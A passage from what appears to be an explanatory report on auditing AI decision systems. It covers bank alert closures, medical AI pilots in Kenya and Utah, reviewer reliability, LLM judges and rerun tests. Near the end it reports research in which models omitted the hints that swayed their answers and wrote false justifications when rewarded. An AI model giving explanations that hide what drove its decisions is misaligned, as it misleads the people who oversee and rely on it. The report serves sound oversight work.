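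An examiner may find that the bank cannot hand over the whole file because the supplier holds part of it. Contracts can also restrict review. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product on terms that forbade any "test or review" of it. The school had the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies must ensure that their contracts let them test the AI tools they buy for public-facing or high-stakes uses. Before signing, a bank would be wise to insist on the same right for itself and on access for its supervisor.

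### Blind and separate verdicts

Reviewers should not see the outcome, since knowing it affects the judgment of even people who consider it irrelevant. Where possible, they should not see the AI's verdict either. A reviewer who opens a file marked "closed, consistent with café trade" starts with a conclusion and a reason for it, and will disagree only if she finds something wrong with them.

Removing the label doesn't hide the AI's verdict if the sample contains only closures, because the reviewers will know the verdict once they are told what they are reviewing. The examiner can mix in some escalated alerts, without saying how many, so that the reviewers have to decide each case for themselves. The examiner can also use these alerts to check whether the reviewers simply close everything.

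The Penda study's 108 reviewers, 29 of them from Kenya, knew nothing about AI Consult or the study's hypotheses. They knew that the visits took place in a Kenyan primary or urgent care setting and which resources were available there. Without this information, a physician used to a large hospital might mark down a clinician for not ordering a scan that the clinic could not provide.

Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access to it and logged what it would have advised. An examiner could ask a bank to do something similar before it starts using a new system. Staff would decide the alerts as usual while the system recorded its own verdicts, so neither could influence the other.

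Two reviewers should decide each case separately and write down their verdicts before discussing it. If the budget does not allow this for every case, a random part of the sample is enough. Two physicians rated each of 1,387 Penda visits, about a quarter of the total, and one physician rated each of the rest. The pairs agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

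After the reviewers record their verdicts, the examiner can show them the AI's decision and explanation. The reviewers can then say whether the explanation fits the evidence, but finding out whether it is the real reason for the decision requires other tests.

### Checklists and overall judgment

Experts can give an overall verdict on a case or answer a checklist of specific questions. For the café alert, the checklist might cover whether the system compared the cash deposits with the expected takings, looked at card sales and opened any linked accounts. Different reviewers will then at least look at the same things, and the examiner can count how often the system skipped each step. If a rule fixes the answer, as with a filing deadline, a checklist may be all she needs.

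A checklist can miss errors of judgment. Suppose the system completed every step on the list, but the café's deposits stayed at $9,500 during three weeks when it was shut for building work. An experienced investigator might notice this at once, but the system's decision to close the case would get full marks on the checklist unless the designer had anticipated deposits from a closed business. On the other hand, an investigator who reads the file as a whole may find the explanation so convincing that she does not notice that the system never opened the linked account.

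Korom and colleagues used both scores and a checklist. Physicians gave each visit separate scores from 1 to 5 for history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. They could compare a visit with example cases on which three physicians had agreed. They then ticked specific failures from a list, such as a missing main diagnosis or one more precise than the evidence supported. The researchers could use the scores to see whether care was better with the AI tool and the checklist to see which failures became more or less common. Wrong main diagnoses and wrong medicines, for instance, were less common among clinicians who had the tool, and none of the listed failures was more common.

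CAR also combines the two approaches, since its audits check both compliance with set standards and how effectively the insurer handles claims. A combined form seems the better choice for most judgment-based decisions. It may be better for reviewers to give their overall verdict first, so that the list does not narrow what they look for. They could revise the verdict afterwards, as long as the form keeps both versions. A shared form will not make experts agree. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health responses used one, and their scores still had little in common.

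### When the reviewers differ

Some reviews leave disagreements unresolved. When two Penda physicians rated the same visit, each rating counted for half, which is reasonable for comparing two groups of clinicians. But an examiner needs a verdict before telling a bank that a particular closure was wrong, so she may ask the two reviewers to discuss the case, or may bring in a third who has not seen their answers.

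The rule for choosing which cases to review can change the result. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals reviews cases differently in each phase. Since January 2026, after the state waived some of its rules, Doctronic has used an AI system to decide whether patients with long-term conditions can renew existing prescriptions. In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a second phase in which clinicians review prescriptions soon after the system issues them, and a third in which they check random samples. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the real-time review covers 250 patients and the later review covers 1,000. Other reporting says the company checks only 10% of cases in the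 second phase.

The published results cover the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case, usually finding the request unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

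The 97% figure is hard to interpret because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed with the AI. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician would presumably have questioned some of the 91% that the first approved. A fairer procedure would also send a random share of the agreed cases for a second opinion, without telling the second physician what the first had decided. Of the two published figures, 91% is the better guide to how often a single physician accepts the AI's recommendation.

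Even that figure probably overstates the system's performance, because the physicians worked for Doctronic, were reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made, and relied on information the AI had gathered. The results also give percentages without the number of cases. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

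The system passed the other 28% of cases to a physician instead of renewing the prescription. Physicians agreed with 69% of the clinical escalations and called the rest overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That may well be right, but the agreement rates from the first five months would then apply only to the old version, and the newly approved cases would be the most borderline ones. Review of every case should restart after such a change.

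Utah has since moved towards more independent review. The state's AI office has begun its own review of the renewals, and in October 2026 the state announced a network of outside evaluators for its health pilots, as Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports. In the acne pilot, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay. In April, the board had called for the renewal pilot to be suspended. The state kept it going but dropped two drugs from the list.

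### Grading errors and tracing their causes

An error count gives a missing date the same weight as a missed launderer, so reviewers need to grade errors by seriousness. For the alerts, a minor error might be one that could not have changed the decision, and a serious error might be a closure that no sensible investigator could defend. The examiner must write these definitions before the review begins. Otherwise, a finding of "no serious errors in 60 files" may only reflect someone's choice to grade the worst error as moderate.

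Reviewers should grade an error by the harm that was foreseeable when the system made the decision. In Utah, Doctronic used a published medical risk framework to grade its disagreements with physicians. After about three months, all of the reported disagreements fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is mildly reassuring, but the company did the grading and graded only cases where a physician had noticed something to disagree with.

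The threshold reviewers set for counting something as an error can matter as much as how they grade it. At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The published figures imply that the reviewing physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. Both percentages would have been far lower under a more lenient standard. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than either percentage because the same physicians applied the same standard to both, without knowing which group each visit came from.

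Patients' reports did not confirm the improvement. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and most people with minor illnesses recover anyway. The review may have detected real improvements in care that the calls were too crude to measure, or improvements on paper that made little difference to patients.

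AI Consult used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while two other OpenAI models that rated the visits found 19% and 22% fewer. A model may rate care by much the same standards as a related model that gave the advice, so the physicians' lower figure is safer to quote.

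After grading the errors, the examiner asks what caused them, since the cause may lie outside the model. In the first weeks at Penda, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as those without it, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda's staff checked the alerts and found them generally sound, so they watched clinicians at work. They found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, and that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. Penda sped up the software and coached its staff. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

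Knowing the cause of an error also helps the examiner find others like it. If the system wrongly closed an alert because it could not read scanned bank statements, she can ask for every closure that depended on a scan. This search may turn up dozens of errors, but she should report them separately from the random sample, because she can't estimate how often the system is wrong from cases she went looking for.

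### Following the trail without fooling oneself

Examiners often want to choose the next file based on the last one. If several early errors involve cafés, it makes sense to pull more café files and to stop when the pattern is clear. But the usual calculations are valid only if the examiner fixed the sample in advance. If she keeps checking the figures and stops the first time they look bad enough, she can fail a good system.

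*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the review as a series of bets. Suppose the bank claims that at least 90% of closures are correct in every sizeable group of customers. The examiner suspects the figure for cafés is nearer 70%, so she starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that she is right. Each wrong closure multiplies her stake by 3, which is the 30% error rate she suspects divided by the 10% maximum the bank claims. Each correct closure multiplies it by 70/90, or about 0.78.

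If exactly 90% of the closures are correct, the stake stays level on average, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 is about 1. If more than 90% are correct, it tends to shrink. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many files she checks. So if it does reach 20, she can stop and reject the bank's claim, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim. Four wrong closures in nine files would be enough. She can switch to a different group after any file, but she has to bet before she sees the answer and draw files at random within the group.

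The researchers tested the method on an AI system that identifies social circumstances, such as unstable housing, in clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The researchers set the minimum agreement at 83%, so the system would have passed on its average. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the flaw's location from the start could prove the flaw existed with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

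Such a review does not measure how often the system is wrong overall, because an examiner who looks for bad cases will find a higher proportion of them than a random sample would contain. If she finds four errors in nine café files, she cannot infer anything from them about the other closures. She still needs the random sample to estimate a monthly error rate.

A clean result is harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues provide a test for passing a system, which the auditor can start only after using up a set budget of cases. Passing means that the auditor's search method did not keep finding a weak group. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed flawed systems because they were bad at finding the flaw.

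### Choosing which decisions a person must check

A bank might also want to catch bad closures before they take effect, without having its staff check all 9,000. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that keeps the share of errors that go unchecked close to a chosen target, such as 10%. If the bank picked closures at random, it would have to check 90% of them to meet that target.

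The rule needs a confidence score for each closure, from either the system or a separate checking model. Staff review every closure that scores below a threshold and spot-check a small random share of the rest, say 5%. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents about 20 errors, nearly all of which went unreviewed. An error found among the low-scoring closures lowers the threshold slightly, because review is already catching errors there and the threshold may be higher than necessary. With these settings, one spot-check error raises the threshold by as much as 170 errors among the low-scoring closures lower it.

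The scores don't have to be accurate. If they are poor, staff have to review more closures, but the limit on escaped errors still holds in the long run, even if the system or its customers change. How long that takes depends on the number of errors. The expected share that escapes can differ from the target by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n*, where *η* is the size of the threshold's steps, *γ* is the spot-check rate and *n* is the expected number of errors. With steps of 0.01 and spot checks of 5%, the maximum difference is 120/*n*. At 230 errors a month, the difference could be 52 percentage points after one month, so the guarantee is useless at that stage. After a year the difference is at most 4.3 points, so no more than about 14% of errors should have escaped.

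In tests on AI responses to harmful requests, the share of errors that went undetected stayed close to the target on one data set. On the other, two of the three versions of the method slightly exceeded the target.

The guarantee assumes that an audit always reveals the true answer. Gibbs and colleagues state this assumption and leave fallible auditors to future work. Their tests met it by counting the reference label as the truth, but staff who review a closed alert have only the evidence and their own judgment. Suppose they wrongly approve a quarter of the bad closures they review. The rule records those closures as correct, so they never affect the threshold, and the 10% target applies only to errors that staff would recognise. Of 230 bad closures in a month, staff would recognise about 172 if they reviewed them, and about 17 of those would escape review. The other 58 would go through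 whether or not anyone reviewed them. In total, about 75 bad closures would go through, which is about a third of them rather than the intended tenth.

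## When reviewers disagree, and how often they are wrong

Staff who miss a quarter of the bad closures they review don't know it, and neither does an examiner who relies on their verdicts. A reference judgment is a measurement with error. *Noise*, an article for managers by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), uses bathroom scales to illustrate two kinds of error. A scale that always reads four pounds too low is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time somebody steps on it is noisy. Reviewers can be both biased and noisy. An examiner can measure their noise by giving several of them the same files, but bias is much harder to detect.

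### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 closed alerts. Both accept 85 of the closures and both reject 5. They split on the other 10, with each reviewer rejecting 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90% of the closures, but chance alone could produce much of that agreement. Each reviewer accepts 90 closures, and two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 82%. They would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

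Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The low figure reflects a real weakness, because when one of these reviewers rejects a closure, the other agrees only half the time. Pairs of physicians who rated the same Penda visits scored even lower on this scale.

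Kappa also depends on how common rejections are. If the two reviewers had both accepted 45 files, both rejected 45 and split on 10, they would again agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. An examiner therefore can't fairly compare a kappa from randomly drawn closures with one from a sample full of risky cases. She should also report the four counts, so that readers can see which way the reviewers disagreed.

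### What averaging can do

For scores on a scale, researchers often report reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the files. If a single reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers who err independently has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.4, three reviewers reach 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, and six reach 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. Doubling the panel again to twelve raises the figure only to 0.89. The early additions help most, but only if each reviewer reaches a verdict alone, because a second reviewer who copies the first adds nothing.

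### Physicians judging preventable deaths

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how unreliable expert review can be. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had physicians read the records of 111 patients who died at seven US veterans' hospitals. The physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. These figures were similar to earlier ones, but when one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others who read the same record usually disagreed.

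Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed these reviews together with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. The reliability of a single review was about 0.23 in the US data and 0.27 in the British data, even though the reviewers were practising doctors who had trained on sample records. At a reliability of 0.25, reaching 0.8 would take 12 independent reviews of one death.

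In the British data, 9.3% of the ratings called a death definitely or probably preventable. After the researchers adjusted statistically for the reviewers' inconsistency, fewer than 1% of the deaths fell in that category. Random errors inflate the count because preventable deaths are rare, which gives reviewers many more chances to call an unavoidable death preventable than the reverse. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculated that even a majority vote of three such reviewers could overestimate the rate by 50% to 100%, and found that reviews generally overestimate the rate substantially when the true rate is below 20%. Bad closures are probably rare too, so an examiner of the invented bank's system faces the same problem.

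Unreliable reviews can still support some conclusions. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues note that an estimate for a whole hospital can average over many cases as well as over reviewers, so it needs far fewer reviews of each case. But they doubt that the reviewers' percentages are true probabilities, and would rather ask how good the care was and track the answers over time. The UK government planned to rank English hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos called the method unsuitable in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (2015), partly because reviewers can't reliably tell whether any one death was avoidable.

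### The insurance company's noise audit

Physicians reviewing deaths have to imagine what would have happened under better care, which is unusually hard. But professionals also disagree widely about routine work, as an insurance company found. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a "noise audit", in which many people independently judge the same cases.

The company's executives wrote detailed descriptions of five representative cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about consistency. For each pair of employees who had judged the same case, the auditors calculated the difference between the two figures as a percentage of their average.

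The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, while most executives had expected 10% or less. At 55%, if one underwriter asks a customer for a premium of $9,500, another might ask the same customer for $16,700, so the price would depend heavily on who was free that day.

Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues report similar results from two financial firms, where professionals (about 70 at one and 50 at the other) spent half a day on two to four cases. Their judgments differed by an average of 48% at one firm and 60% at the other, but managers had expected 5% to 10%. People with at least five years in the job disagreed roughly as much as the rest. The article suggests that experience makes people more confident, but that without quick feedback it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate or consistent.

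strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* (2021), a review of the book, summarises its three sources of noise. Some people are stricter than others overall (level noise), people react differently to particular cases (pattern noise), and the same person may judge the same case differently on another day (occasion noise). In the British hospital data, differences in overall strictness made up about 14% of the variation in ratings, and a mixture of the other two made up 58%. An examiner can adjust for a strict reviewer if she assigns files at random. She can reduce the rest only by collecting more verdicts.

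### Why shared bias stays hidden

Nobody at the insurer knew the correct premium for any of the cases, and the auditors didn't need to. Suppose each underwriter's figure is the correct premium, plus an error that all underwriters share, plus an error of their own. Subtracting one underwriter's figure from another's for the same case removes the correct premium and the shared error, leaving only the difference between their own errors.

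The audit cannot detect an error that all the reviewers share. If every underwriter had learned to price fraud cover 30% too low, their quotes could match perfectly and the company would still lose money. Similarly, reviewers trained on the same manual may all wrongly regard cash businesses as harmless and so agree on every café.

Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error. If a file has one right verdict and two reviewers give opposite ones, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of files, their error rates must therefore average at least 5%. The average could be much higher, because both reviewers could be wrong about every file on which they agree.

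### Correcting a finding for reviewer error

If the examiner knows how often reviewers err in each direction, she can correct the overall result. Suppose they catch 80% of wrong closures and also reject 5% of sound ones. If they reject 10% of a random sample, the true share of wrong closures, *p*, must satisfy

0.10 = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

so *p* = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. If they had rejected 5%, the answer would be zero, since they would reject that many files even if every closure were sound. A rejection rate of 3% would give a negative answer, which would mean that chance had favoured the bank or that the assumed error rates were wrong.

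For the bank's 9,000 closures, a 10% rejection rate would look like this:

| | Reviewers reject | Reviewers accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Sound closures | 420 | 7,980 | 8,400 |
| Total | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

Nearly half of the rejected closures are sound, and the correction can't identify which ones, so a bank could accept the 6.7% estimate and still reasonably dispute any single finding. If three independent reviewers with these error rates voted on each file, the majority would catch about 90% of wrong closures and reject fewer than 1% of sound ones, so about nine in ten rejections would be right. A majority of three was not enough for the hospital reviewers because they were much less reliable.

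Reviewer error also makes a small sample harder to interpret. If all 60 files in an examiner's sample are sound, these reviewers will still reject about three on average, and they have a 95% chance of rejecting at least one. Correcting for reviewer error increases the sampling error by a third, because the correction divides it by 0.75. If the 10% came from 300 files, the true error rate could be between about 2% and 11%, even if the reviewers' own error rates were known exactly.

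### Planted files

The examiner can learn those error rates by planting files for which experts have already agreed on the correct verdict. She might take a correctly closed alert about a café and add cash deposits from three weeks when the café was shut. After a separate panel confirmed that no sensible investigator would close the altered alert, she would mix it in with the real files. A customer's later conviction would not be enough to make a file suitable for planting.

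If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 flawed files, their estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. Estimating the rate of false rejections takes even more files, because when wrong closures are rare, the estimated share of wrong closures depends heavily on that rate. If the reviewers reject 5 of 100 sound planted files, the true rate of false rejections could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If they also reject 10% of the closures under review, a false rejection rate of 2% would mean that about 10% of those closures were wrong, while a rate of 11% would mean that none were. With 20 rejections among 400 sound files, the plausible range for false rejections narrows to about 3% to 8%, and the implied share of wrong closures to between 3% and 9%.

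Planted files tend to be too easy, because experts can settle the answer in advance only when a case is fairly clear. The bank's real mistakes include unclear cases, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of them. Planting some subtle flaws as well as obvious ones helps. Reviewers can know that some files are planted, as long as they can't tell which, because any extra care they take will then apply to the real files too.

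### Estimating error from disagreement alone

Statisticians have also found ways to estimate reviewers' error rates without any files whose right answer is known. Walter and Irwig review such methods in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*. Medical researchers developed these methods for diagnostic tests that had no definitive result to compare against. The best-known method, which Hui and Walter published in 1980, needs two tests and two populations.

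For the bank, two reviewers would judge the same files from two groups, such as high-risk customers and everyone else. Each file has four possible outcomes: both reviewers reject it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of files with each outcome add up to 100%, so each group gives three independent figures, for a total of six. That is enough to solve for the six unknowns: each reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate, and the share of wrong closures in each group. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in that "wrong" and "sound" are swapped, and the examiner takes the one in which the reviewers do better than chance.

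Suppose 30% of high-risk closures and 5% of the others are wrong, and both reviewers have the error rates used above. Both reviewers would reject about 19% of the high-risk closures and 3% of the others. Exactly one reviewer would reject about 16% of the high-risk closures and 11% of the others. The examiner sees only these four rejection percentages and infers the error rates from them.

The calculation works only if the share of wrong closures differs between the groups, since otherwise the second group adds no information. Reviewers must also be equally accurate in both groups, which may not be true if seeing that a customer is high-risk makes them more suspicious.

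The assumption most likely to fail is independence. Among wrong closures, and separately among sound ones, one reviewer's mistake must not make the other's more likely. Suppose a fifth of the wrong closures look so innocent that both reviewers treat them exactly like sound ones, and both catch all the rest. The method would then estimate that the reviewers catch every wrong closure, and it would underestimate the number of wrong closures by a fifth. This error could not be detected from the figures, because six equations with six unknowns leave no spare data for testing the assumption.

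With more reviewers, one group of files can be enough. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa, then fitted a model that assumes two hidden classes of death. They estimated that 8.4% of the deaths belonged to one class, and that a single reviewer would detect 25% of those and correctly clear 99.4% of the rest. These estimates are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0 to 32% for the detection rate and 55% to 99.7% for the clearance rate.

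It was also unclear what the smaller class contained. Any one reviewer had an even chance of giving a death in that class the lowest preventability rating, so the researchers labelled these deaths only "possibly preventable". Such a model groups files by how reviewers respond to them, and those groups may not match the truth the examiner wants to know. Planted files seem the better first choice for a supervisor, with the statistical estimate as a check on them.

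### When more than one verdict is defensible

These corrections assume that when reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. That assumption fails when a question has no single right answer. The psychiatrists who rated mental health responses disagreed because they had different, coherent views of good care, and careful investigators may likewise disagree about a café.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate if a case can have several correct ratings. They trace differences between ratings to raters interpreting the case differently, making mistakes, or having to tick one answer when they consider two reasonable. Most rating forms record only the tick, so a reader can't tell which of these caused a difference.

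The effect of forcing a choice can be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts could reasonably be either escalated or closed, and that human reviewers who have to choose escalate all 20. One AI reviewer assesses every alert exactly as they do but closes the 20 ambiguous ones, so it agrees with them on 80. Another misjudges 10 of the clear alerts but escalates the ambiguous ones, so it agrees on 90, and a bank that chose by agreement would pick it even though it is worse. In the final version of their study, which covered 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method chose AI reviewers that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by asking raters for every answer they considered reasonable.

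The remedy takes little work. A form for closed alerts could offer "should have been escalated", "reasonable either way" and "right to close". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per case on a form that covered every possible view worked as well for selecting AI reviewers as three ratings per case on a form that forced a choice. They also prove that, in general, the missing views can't be reconstructed from forced choices, even if the raters make no mistakes.

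A form like this suits the US standard for suspicious activity reports, under which an examiner should not object to a decision merely because she would have decided differently. She can count a closure as wrong only if the reviewers consider it unreasonable, and report the "either way" cases separately. Before she sees the results, she should decide how many reviewers must find a closure reasonable for her to accept it. This is a policy choice, because supervisors would disagree about whether a closure is defensible if one investigator in ten would defend it.

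To tell slips from real differences, the examiner can show each reviewer the other's reasons after both have recorded a verdict. A reviewer who overlooked the closed café will probably change her mind, which shows that she had made a slip. If both considered the same facts and neither changes her mind, the case may be open. They should reply separately and in writing, so that the junior reviewer doesn't simply give way. This can help explain a disagreement, but it may not improve the scores. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that discussion between reviewers did not make hospital reviews more reliable.

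Experts can also agree and still provide a poor reference. The MIT Sloan Management Review article by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina describes an AI tool that predicted from a single mammogram whether a patient had cancer. Its developers had a panel of radiologists decide the "correct" answers from that image alone. The tool then outperformed every expert in the test, which made headlines.

Radiologists normally compare several images taken over time, examine the patient, consider her family history and, if necessary, order a biopsy. The managers who were considering the tool concluded that judging from a single image would be dangerous, and decided to develop a different tool with better labels. The article calls the recorded verdicts "know-what" and the way experts reach them "know-how". A panel given only the information the bank's system had can judge whether the system used it well,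 but not whether the information was enough. Here too, the panel's members may agree because they all lack the same facts.

Some fields have no better standard. According to the article, for example, experts have no agreed method for checking the boundary of a brain tumour. In such cases, Harvey and colleagues recommend what they call symmetry, which means treating each measurement as provisionally true and examining what follows. If a panel and an AI system keep disagreeing about one kind of customer, the examiner would investigate the assumptions behind both before deciding which to correct.

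### AI models as reviewers

A language model can read 9,000 closures a month, which is too many for a human panel. To validate the model, an examiner has it and several people judge the same files independently, then compares their verdicts. The natural benchmark is how well the people agree with each other. If two investigators reach a kappa of 0.44 with each other, a model that reaches 0.44 with either of them agrees about as well as another investigator would.

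As with the vendor's 95% figure, the direction of the disagreements matters as well as their number. If people reject 10% of closures and a model rejects only half of those, the two agree on 95% of files, but the model's estimate of the rejection rate is 5%, half what it should be.

Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues praised simple formulas because they always return the same output for the same input. Language models don't reliably do this. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI judges give inconsistent scores when they rate the same text more than once. Averaging several runs of a model reduces this scatter, but the runs aren't independent reviews because they share the model's biases. Different models can also share errors.

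An AI judge can also be consistent on average and still contradict itself on many documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar had AI judges compare summaries of documents in pairs and looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of the judgments they checked did not fit a consistent ranking. But each document has many sets of three summaries, and 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circular preference. Gupta and Kumar also replaced single scores with ranges built to contain the correct score with a chosen probability. The judge is less reliable on cases with wide ranges, so an examiner could send those cases to a person.

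Researchers have found that an answer's length, its style and the order of the alternatives can also influence an AI judge's verdict, though none of these should matter. An AI reviewer might therefore favour a bank whose system writes long, polished explanations. It might also favour a system built on a related model, as may have happened when OpenAI models rated the Penda visits.

A small human sample can correct many of these errors in the overall rate, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The model judges every file, people judge a random sample of them, and the examiner adjusts the model's overall rate by the average difference between the model's and the people's judgments on that sample. Suppose the model rejects 12% of all 9,000 closures. In a random sample of 300, it rejects 33 files (11%), while a human panel rejects 24 (8%). The model is three percentage points too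 strict on the sample, so the corrected overall rate is 12 − 3 = 9%.

How much the model helps depends on how often it agrees with the panel on individual files. If the two disagree on 11 of the 300 files, the margin of error is about 2.1 points, compared with 3.1 for the panel's verdicts alone. Without the model, the examiner would need about 620 human reviews to get the margin down to 2.1 points. If the model and panel disagree on 21 files, the margin is 3.0 points, so the model adds almost nothing even though it agrees with the panel on 93% of files.

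The human sample has to come from the same system and period as the files it corrects. If the bank starts writing longer explanations in April and the model favours them, a correction from March will be wrong. A correction that is accurate overall can also hide opposite errors for different customers, such as being too lenient with cafés and too harsh on charities. The examiner therefore needs human reviews in every group she reports on.

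The method corrects the model only towards the panel's verdicts, and Guerdan and colleagues point out that faults in the human ratings carry over into the result. In this example, 9% estimates the share of closures the panel would reject if it read them all. If the panel's members catch 80% of wrong closures and reject 5% of sound ones, about 5.3% of closures are actually wrong.

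## Testing the AI's stated reasons and its consistency

A panel that reads a closed alert can judge whether the evidence supported the closure, but it can't tell what the system would have done with slightly different evidence. An examiner can find out by changing the evidence and submitting the alert again. A human investigator who gets the café alert a second time with the owner's name changed may remember the first file and repeat his verdict. An AI system usually starts each case afresh, so the examiner can submit the same alert 50 times, or 50 versions of it, and compare the decisions. Most of these tests don't require knowing which customers were laundering money.

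### What a rerun requires

The rerun has to use the same model version with the same instructions and settings. If the supplier replaced the March model in May, an examiner in June can test only the new one, and a different decision may be due to the update. A bank can guard against this by requiring the supplier to keep old versions available for a set period.

The examiner also needs the inputs that the system originally received, which is one reason to store them in the case file. Those inputs are harder to reproduce if the system looks up information. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a design that retrieves the customer's profile, the latest version of the bank's policies and, where available, records of similar past cases. If the examiner reran a March alert in June, such a system might apply the June policy, or it might retrieve its own March decision and be influenced by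 it. The examiner therefore needs a snapshot of everything the system could search in March, or at least a record of what it retrieved.

What an examiner can learn from these tests also depends on which outputs they can see. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) considers an outside auditor who submits applications to a credit model. The auditor may see only the decisions, or may also see the model's scores or the raw numbers behind them. Suppose the invented bank's system escalates any alert that scores above 0.50, and changing the café owner's name raises the score from 0.41 to 0.48. The decision stays the same, but an examiner who can see the scores learns that the name has an effect.

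Even a frozen system with stored inputs may give different answers, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Engineers can often make a model pick the likeliest word every time. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran small models this way, and they repeated their original choice in all 1,264 checks. But if the bank's live system uses random choice, the examiner should keep the live settings and run each case several times, because switching the randomness off would mean testing a different system.

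### Why the written reasons are weak evidence

This testing is useful even when the file already contains a reason for the closure, because a language model's explanation is more text that the model has produced and does not necessarily describe what drove the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the decision, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. "Closed, consistent with café trade" would be incomplete if the owner's name also counted in his favour, and unsound if the system would have closed the alert whatever the trading records showed.

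In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint.

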